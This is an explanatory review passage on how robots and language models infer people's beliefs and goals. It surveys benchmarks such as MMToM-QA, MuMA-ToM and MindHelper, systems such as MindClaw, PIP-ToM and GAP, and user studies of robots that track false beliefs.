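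This depends on the designer knowing which features the evaluator cares about and what she believes about each sample. Lang and Forré consider that unrealistic, so they propose a weaker condition called covering. One model covers another if, for every set of values in the second, some set in the first gives the same true worth to all behaviour and the same scores to all observations. The designer's model can therefore use different features from the evaluator's, as long as it can reproduce every combination of worth and scores that hers allows. If it covers hers and is complete, it leads to the correct values.

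These two requirements are in tension. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but covering them never reduces the ambiguity and may increase it. In one example, an evaluator can watch only from below as a hand moves around a grid of four squares and presses a button. Her features ignore the grid's orientation. A model with a separate feature for every position and action covers hers but leaves her values ambiguous. Adding the assumption that she doesn't care about orientation makes the model complete.

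Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain most of the concepts people use. They describe this proposal as preliminary. They prove their results about ambiguity and covering and illustrate them with small examples, but they do not test the method on real evaluators. To check that a model covers an evaluator's beliefs, a designer would probably also need to know a good deal about those beliefs already.

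The alternative is to correct the evaluator's beliefs, just as the robot could tell the man about the petrol. A developer could show her the full record of what the system did. This takes longer, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations of this kind with many quicker ones. They also suggest letting her question the system about what she could not see, but that would help only if its answers were truthful, which researchers do not yet know how to guarantee.

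## What tests of robots and language models show

A helper must be able to report what a person believes, work out what she wants, and use both when it acts. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a robot might correctly answer that Ana thinks the tea is in cupboard A but do nothing while she searches for it. Most published tests consist only of questions, whose answers are much easier to mark than a robot's behaviour in a kitchen.

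### Questions about beliefs and goals

MMToM-QA, which Chuanyang Jin and colleagues published in 2024, contains 600 questions about people looking for things in simulated homes. Some questions are about the person's beliefs and others are about the person's goal, and researchers score the two kinds separately. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

MuMA-ToM, a test from 2025, involves two people. Its questions cover what one person believes, whether she is trying to help or hinder the other (her social goal), and what she thinks the other is trying to do. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, give an example of how these are connected. Jessica knows a magazine is on the table but tells Kevin it is in the bedroom cabinet. He looks there and finds nothing. Jessica was probably trying to hinder him. If she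 had believed the magazine was in the cabinet, the same words would have been an attempt to help.

The table shows the reported percentage of correct answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2026. PDDL-Mind and PIP-ToM are programs that organize the evidence for a language model.

| System | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals | MuMA-ToM: beliefs | MuMA-ToM: social goals | MuMA-ToM: beliefs about goals |
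|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o with PDDL-Mind | 91.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 99.7 | 91.3 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

On MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4 answers questions about beliefs as well as people do but does no better than guessing on questions about goals. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. In their hidden-goal study, Sikes and Sreedharan also found that language models often missed goals and invented others.

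With the right support, however, models can answer the goal questions. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard, said and done, and uses only the evidence in that record to adjust the score of each possible answer. In a made-up example, a model initially gives "Jessica was trying to help" a score of 0.6 and "Jessica was trying to hinder" a score of 0.5. Jessica had seen the magazine on the table, so the program might multiply the first score by 0.5 and the second by 1.6. The scores become 0.3 and 0.8, and the probability that she was trying to hinder rises to 0.73. Without such a record, a model may answer as if Jessica knew something that only the viewer knows.

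PDDL-Mind translates the story into a formal description of the world and checks that each event is possible. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), it answers 88.3 per cent of all MMToM-QA questions correctly with these checks and 77.4 per cent without them. Some mistakes that look like failures to understand people are therefore failures to keep track of events.

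PDDL-Mind's score also falls, to 74.9 per cent, if nobody describes in advance what kinds of objects and actions the stories contain. PIP-ToM similarly relies on rules written for each type of question, and it starts from a written record of events that another program extracts from the video. A home robot would have to produce that record itself, and it would not have a list of two possible goals to choose from.

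### Deciding when to help

*MindPower*, the 2025 benchmark with the scene about David's missing mug, requires a model to propose help as well as explain a person's mind. It has 590 examples, each pairing a video with text. In some, the robot should correct a person's false belief, and in others it has to work out an unstated goal and complete a step towards it. The model watches the whole video, describes what happened and the relevant beliefs, desires and intentions, and then proposes what the robot should decide and do.

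The earlier test shows the model the whole video, so the model doesn't have to choose when to help. Its 2026 successor, MindHelper, connects the model to a running simulation of a home, where the robot has to act at the right moment and otherwise stay silent. Some of the people in its scenes are children or use wheelchairs. As in the scene with David's apple, a person with a false belief needs help only when the belief stops them from making progress.

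Zhang and colleagues, who created MindHelper, also built a system for it called MindClaw. MindClaw keeps a belief table, which records where each object is and where each person thinks it is. For Ana's kitchen, the table would contain these entries:

| | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Cupboard B | Cupboard A |
| Where Ana thinks it is | Cupboard A | Cupboard A |

After each observation, MindClaw chooses whether to update the belief table, reason about someone's mental state, plan an action or do nothing. It acts on a mismatch in the table only if it judges that the mismatch is hindering the person, which depends on what she is trying to do. The table does not record her goal, so a separate reasoning step has to infer it.

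Zhang and colleagues compared MindClaw with nine existing models that process images or video as well as text. Five of the systems are shown here. Qwen3-VL dates from 2025, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from 2026.

| System | Helped in time when needed (%) | Stayed silent when not needed (%) | Completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59 | 99.51 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 86.61 | 2.25 |
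| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05 | 94.27 | 0.00 |
| OneThinker | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| MindClaw | 35.71 | 99.90 | 14.36 |

MindClaw's rate of timely help is 36.63 per cent in the paper's abstract and slightly lower in its table of results. By either figure, it failed to help in time on almost two-thirds of the occasions when someone needed help. The nine other models gave timely help on at most 12.05 per cent of occasions and completed at most 3.80 per cent of the tasks.

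The high scores for silence are misleading. OneThinker never acted, so it was silent whenever it should have been. A robot that never acted would average 50 per cent across the first two columns. GPT-5.4 averages 55 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 43 per cent, less than a robot that never acted, because it sometimes interfered when nobody needed help and never gave needed help in time.

MindClaw completed no tasks without its belief table, but the researchers designed the rest of the program around the table, so a different system might manage without one. MindClaw also uses rules that the researchers derived from successful and failed practice runs in the benchmark. Without these rules, it completed 3.06 per cent of the tasks, fewer than GPT-5.4. One common error was failing to record what a person believed. The other models had no practice in the benchmark, so MindClaw's advantage comes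 partly from its experience with this kind of scene.

MindHelper also counts it as a mistake to correct a false belief before it has caused a problem, even though a robot that told Ana about the tea before she opened A might save her some time. The results don't show how newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, would do.

### From correct beliefs to completed tasks

A robot may fail to help because it misunderstood the person, or because it planned badly despite understanding her. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by giving models the correct beliefs and observing what they did.

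In the household tests, simulated agents have different information about where things are. The model coordinates them by assigning jobs, sending messages and telling them to explore. The model is given the goal of each task, such as which objects the agents need to collect. The researchers first asked the models what each agent believed. They also told the models what each agent believed and asked where a particular agent would go to fetch an object. They then had the models run each task twice, once with this information about the agents' beliefs and once without it.

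| Model | Outdated beliefs identified (of 247) | Correct choices when told the beliefs (of 218) | Tasks completed without being told (of 40) | Tasks completed when told (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 218 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 | 216 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 218 | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 158 | 218 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 233 | 218 | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 218 | 218 | 38 | 40 |

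Supplying the agents' beliefs to Qwen3.5-27B raised the number of tasks it completed from 22 to 30, so not knowing those beliefs had been a real obstacle. Supplying them to the 9B version made no useful difference. That model could predict where an agent would look in 216 of 218 cases, but it completed almost no tasks. In 35 of the 40 tasks, it kept sending agents to explore and never assigned anyone a job.

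The question about where an agent would look is also easier than it sounds, because once the model has a list of the agent's beliefs, it only has to find the right entry. Completing a task is harder because the model has to decide which object to deal with next, who should fetch it and whether that agent needs more information.

Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38 tasks without help, although it identified only 158 of the 247 outdated beliefs. One explanation is that a coordinator doesn't always need to know what someone believes if it can send them to look. Yin and colleagues also ran three simple scripts on 43 tasks. A script that started from the agents' beliefs completed 42, and one that started by exploring completed 39. A script that started from where things really were completed only 13, perhaps because an instruction based on a fact that an agent doesn't know is of little use to that agent.

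These results are good evidence that a model can understand a person's beliefs and still fail to help. The researchers ran each test only once, so the results are weaker evidence about differences between particular models. A change from 38 tasks to 37, for example, could easily be chance. The researchers also always gave the models the goal, so the study does not show how well they would help someone whose goal they had to infer.

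### Helping without being asked

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, classify robots by how much they know before they act. A reactive robot knows both the person's goal and how she will pursue it, while a collaborative robot knows only the goal. A robot that gives unprompted help knows neither and has to learn by watching her. Patel and Chernova concentrate on unprompted help because giving instructions is itself work.

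Researchers usually test such robots on recordings of people's routines. If the robot predicts that someone will put a bowl on the table and the recording shows her doing so, the prediction counts as a success. But a recording can't show how a person would react to the robot's mistakes. If the robot leaves a cereal bowl on the counter, a real person might eat there, move the bowl to the table or put it back in the cupboard.

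Patel and Chernova therefore built a simulated user who can respond in these ways. The user follows routines from three simulated households, and the language model GPT-4o mini chooses whether to accept, undo or change what the robot has done. In a simpler version, the user ignores the robot's choices and carries on with the usual routine, skipping any work the robot has already done.

Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677 on recordings, but only 0.216 and 0.002 with the user who reacted. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a robot does the wrong thing or misses a chance to help. The robots learned from what happened in the home, including the effects of their own mistakes, so one error could lead to more.

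The table shows how much work each robot saved, as a percentage of the actions the user would have taken alone. A negative number means undoing the robot's actions took more work than the robot saved.

| Method | User who reacts | User who keeps to the routine |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 16.6 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | −174.5 | 19.5 |
| GAP | 17.7 | 30.8 |
| A robot that knows what the user will do next | 44.4 | 51.3 |

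GAP is Patel and Chernova's own method. It groups a person's past actions into goals, such as making a cereal breakfast, and learns the steps she usually takes for each one. It then estimates her current goal and predicts her next one. It also learns which placements she accepts and avoids repeating one she has just undone. GAP's actions were more often correct when they served her current goal than when they served one she had not yet started. With the reacting user, the rates were 62 and 53 per cent.

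These savings leave out some of the trouble a robot might cause. If it puts a bowl where the user doesn't expect it, she has to search for it. Patel and Chernova count these cases separately, and with GAP they came to 11.7 per cent of the user's normal actions. Moving the bowl makes her belief about its location false, but GAP does not model her beliefs, so it has no way to detect that she needs to be told. The results also depend on how well a language model imitates a person's reactions, which Patel and Chernova say needs to be checked in studies with real users.

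A robot that correctly predicts someone's next step can still get in her way. *ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone taking out a full rubbish bag. A robot that predicts she will tie the bag might reach for it just as she does. Getting a new bag ready would be more useful. To choose well, the robot needs to know both her goal and which steps she intends to do herself.

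Their benchmark contains 5,383 videos of 75 tasks in homes and other places. For each task, a diagram shows which steps depend on others and which can happen at the same time. The researchers' own system, which used these diagrams to choose the robot's actions, saved 0.25 more steps than strong commercial models and chose parallel work more often. Because the system depends on the diagrams, a robot in an unfamiliar home would first have to work out how the task is organized. The people in the videos also cannot respond to the robot's actions.

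### How people judge a robot that models their minds

Angelopoulos and colleagues asked 110 people to work with a simulated robot online. The robot had to put away a teddy bear and a ball, and each participant chose which it should pick up first. Fog then covered the room, and the toys swapped places. A participant who had asked for the teddy bear on the left would now be sending the robot to the ball.

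The model behind the robot is a version of Baker and colleagues' Bayesian theory of mind. It jointly infers where the participant thinks the toys are and which one they want first. Each participant saw one of four versions of the robot:

| What the robot considers | What it does after the swap |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Goes to the chosen place, says that someone seems to have moved the toys, and asks which one to pick up |
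| Beliefs only | Says that someone seems to have swapped the toys, then picks up the one in front of it |
| Desires only | Goes to the chosen place and says it is picking up the object the participant suggested |
| Neither | Goes to the other place and says it is picking up the object |

Participants rated how well they understood the robot, how predictable it was and whether it behaved as they expected. Both versions that considered beliefs had higher combined scores than either version that did not. Participants also answered questions about how well the robot seemed to understand them. On these questions, the version that considered both beliefs and desires scored higher than the two versions that did not consider beliefs. The belief-only version scored significantly higher than the version that considered neither, but not significantly higher than the desire-only version.

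Neither combined score differed significantly between the robot that considered beliefs and desires and the one that considered only beliefs. The study therefore clearly supports telling people about a change they have missed, but offers little evidence that considering their desires as well improves their impression of the robot. Trust differed significantly only between the belief-only robot and the one that considered neither, although the researchers had expected people to trust the most transparent robot most.

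The ratings may depend more on what the robots said than on the models they used. Of the four versions, only the two that considered beliefs told participants that the toys had moved. A robot with no model of anyone's mind could have said the same thing. The desire-only version also said it was picking up the suggested object while it picked up the other toy. The study measured people's opinions of the robot but not whether they got the toy they wanted sooner.

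In a separate demonstration, the researchers examined what the model inferred after the robot told a person who wanted the ball that the toys had moved. If the person sent the robot to the other place, the model inferred that they now knew where the ball was. If the person told the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, the model inferred that they still had the false belief. But the person might have believed the robot and decided that the order didn't matter. Even with only two toys and two places, this example has the same ambiguity between belief and desire as Ana's kitchen.

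People's own reports can help researchers check the beliefs a model infers. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) modelled real people's decisions during disasters. Their model tracks several connected beliefs, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured", and uses them to predict whether someone will look for information, wait, prepare or leave. They trained it without data on what anyone believed, then compared the beliefs it inferred with what people had reported separately. They say the inferred beliefs were consistent with the reports and that the model predicted actions much better than earlier methods.

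This model has no variable for what people want. It can still predict evacuations because most people in danger want to protect themselves, as we assumed earlier about Ana and the kitchen fire. It might be worse at predicting the behavior of someone who knows that a fire is coming and stays to save her animals. To explain why she stayed, it would have to attribute different beliefs to her.

### When good results hide a mistake

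A system can act correctly without considering what a person believes. Yin and colleagues showed this with a second set of tests, in which five agents have to schedule five meetings. Some agents learn that a colleague's commitment can no longer be moved, and others don't. The model has to identify what each agent believes about everyone's calendar and the best plan for that agent given those beliefs.

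Claude Opus 5.5 described the beliefs correctly in all 455 cases used to compare the models, but it found the best plan in only 309. The household tests showed the same gap between knowing and acting. Finding the best plan also often didn't require reasoning about beliefs. In 466 of a set of 485 planning cases, the best plan given the real calendars was also the best plan given the agent's beliefs. A program that planned perfectly but ignored the agents' beliefs would therefore score 96 per cent on that set.

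Only the other 19 cases, where the agent's beliefs lead to a different best plan, test whether a model uses those beliefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each got 10. The two smaller Qwen models got none. These cases come from only six scheduling problems, so the exact ranking may not be reliable, but they measure perspective-taking better than the overall score does.

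The questions about beliefs have a similar weakness. In cases where the news was private, a program that assumed every agent's beliefs matched the real calendars would get 98.5 per cent of the individual entries right, because most entries hadn't changed, but it would miss every false belief. For the same reason, a robot that assumed Ana always knew where things were would usually be right about her beliefs, but would fail whenever she was looking in the wrong place.

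Success with real people can be just as hard to interpret. MindZero's helper made people faster at household tasks, and participants found AssistanceZero useful, but neither result shows that the system correctly inferred what people believed.

Another way to test whether a system uses beliefs and desires is to change them and see whether its predictions change. Doering and colleagues did this with their model of simulated pedestrians, which has to use its estimates of a pedestrian's beliefs and desires to predict a destination. When they changed the desire to a different kind of activity, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that offered it. When they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the model was less likely to predict a visit there, although this effect was less straightforward.

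They also trained a similar network that learned to estimate the same beliefs and desires but did not have to use those estimates in its predictions. The two networks predicted where pedestrians would go about equally well, so accuracy alone could not show which one relied on the estimates.

Researchers can test a robot in the same way even if they can't edit its internal estimates. In Ana's kitchen, they could run four versions of the scene, varying whether Ana sees her flatmate move the tea and whether she says she wants tea or coffee. She would walk towards cupboard A in every version except the one where she wants tea and saw it being moved. A robot that uses both her beliefs and her desires should offer to show her the tea only when she wants tea and didn't see it being moved. A robot that offers whenever she missed the move, even when she wants coffee, is using only her beliefs, and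 one that offers every time is using neither.
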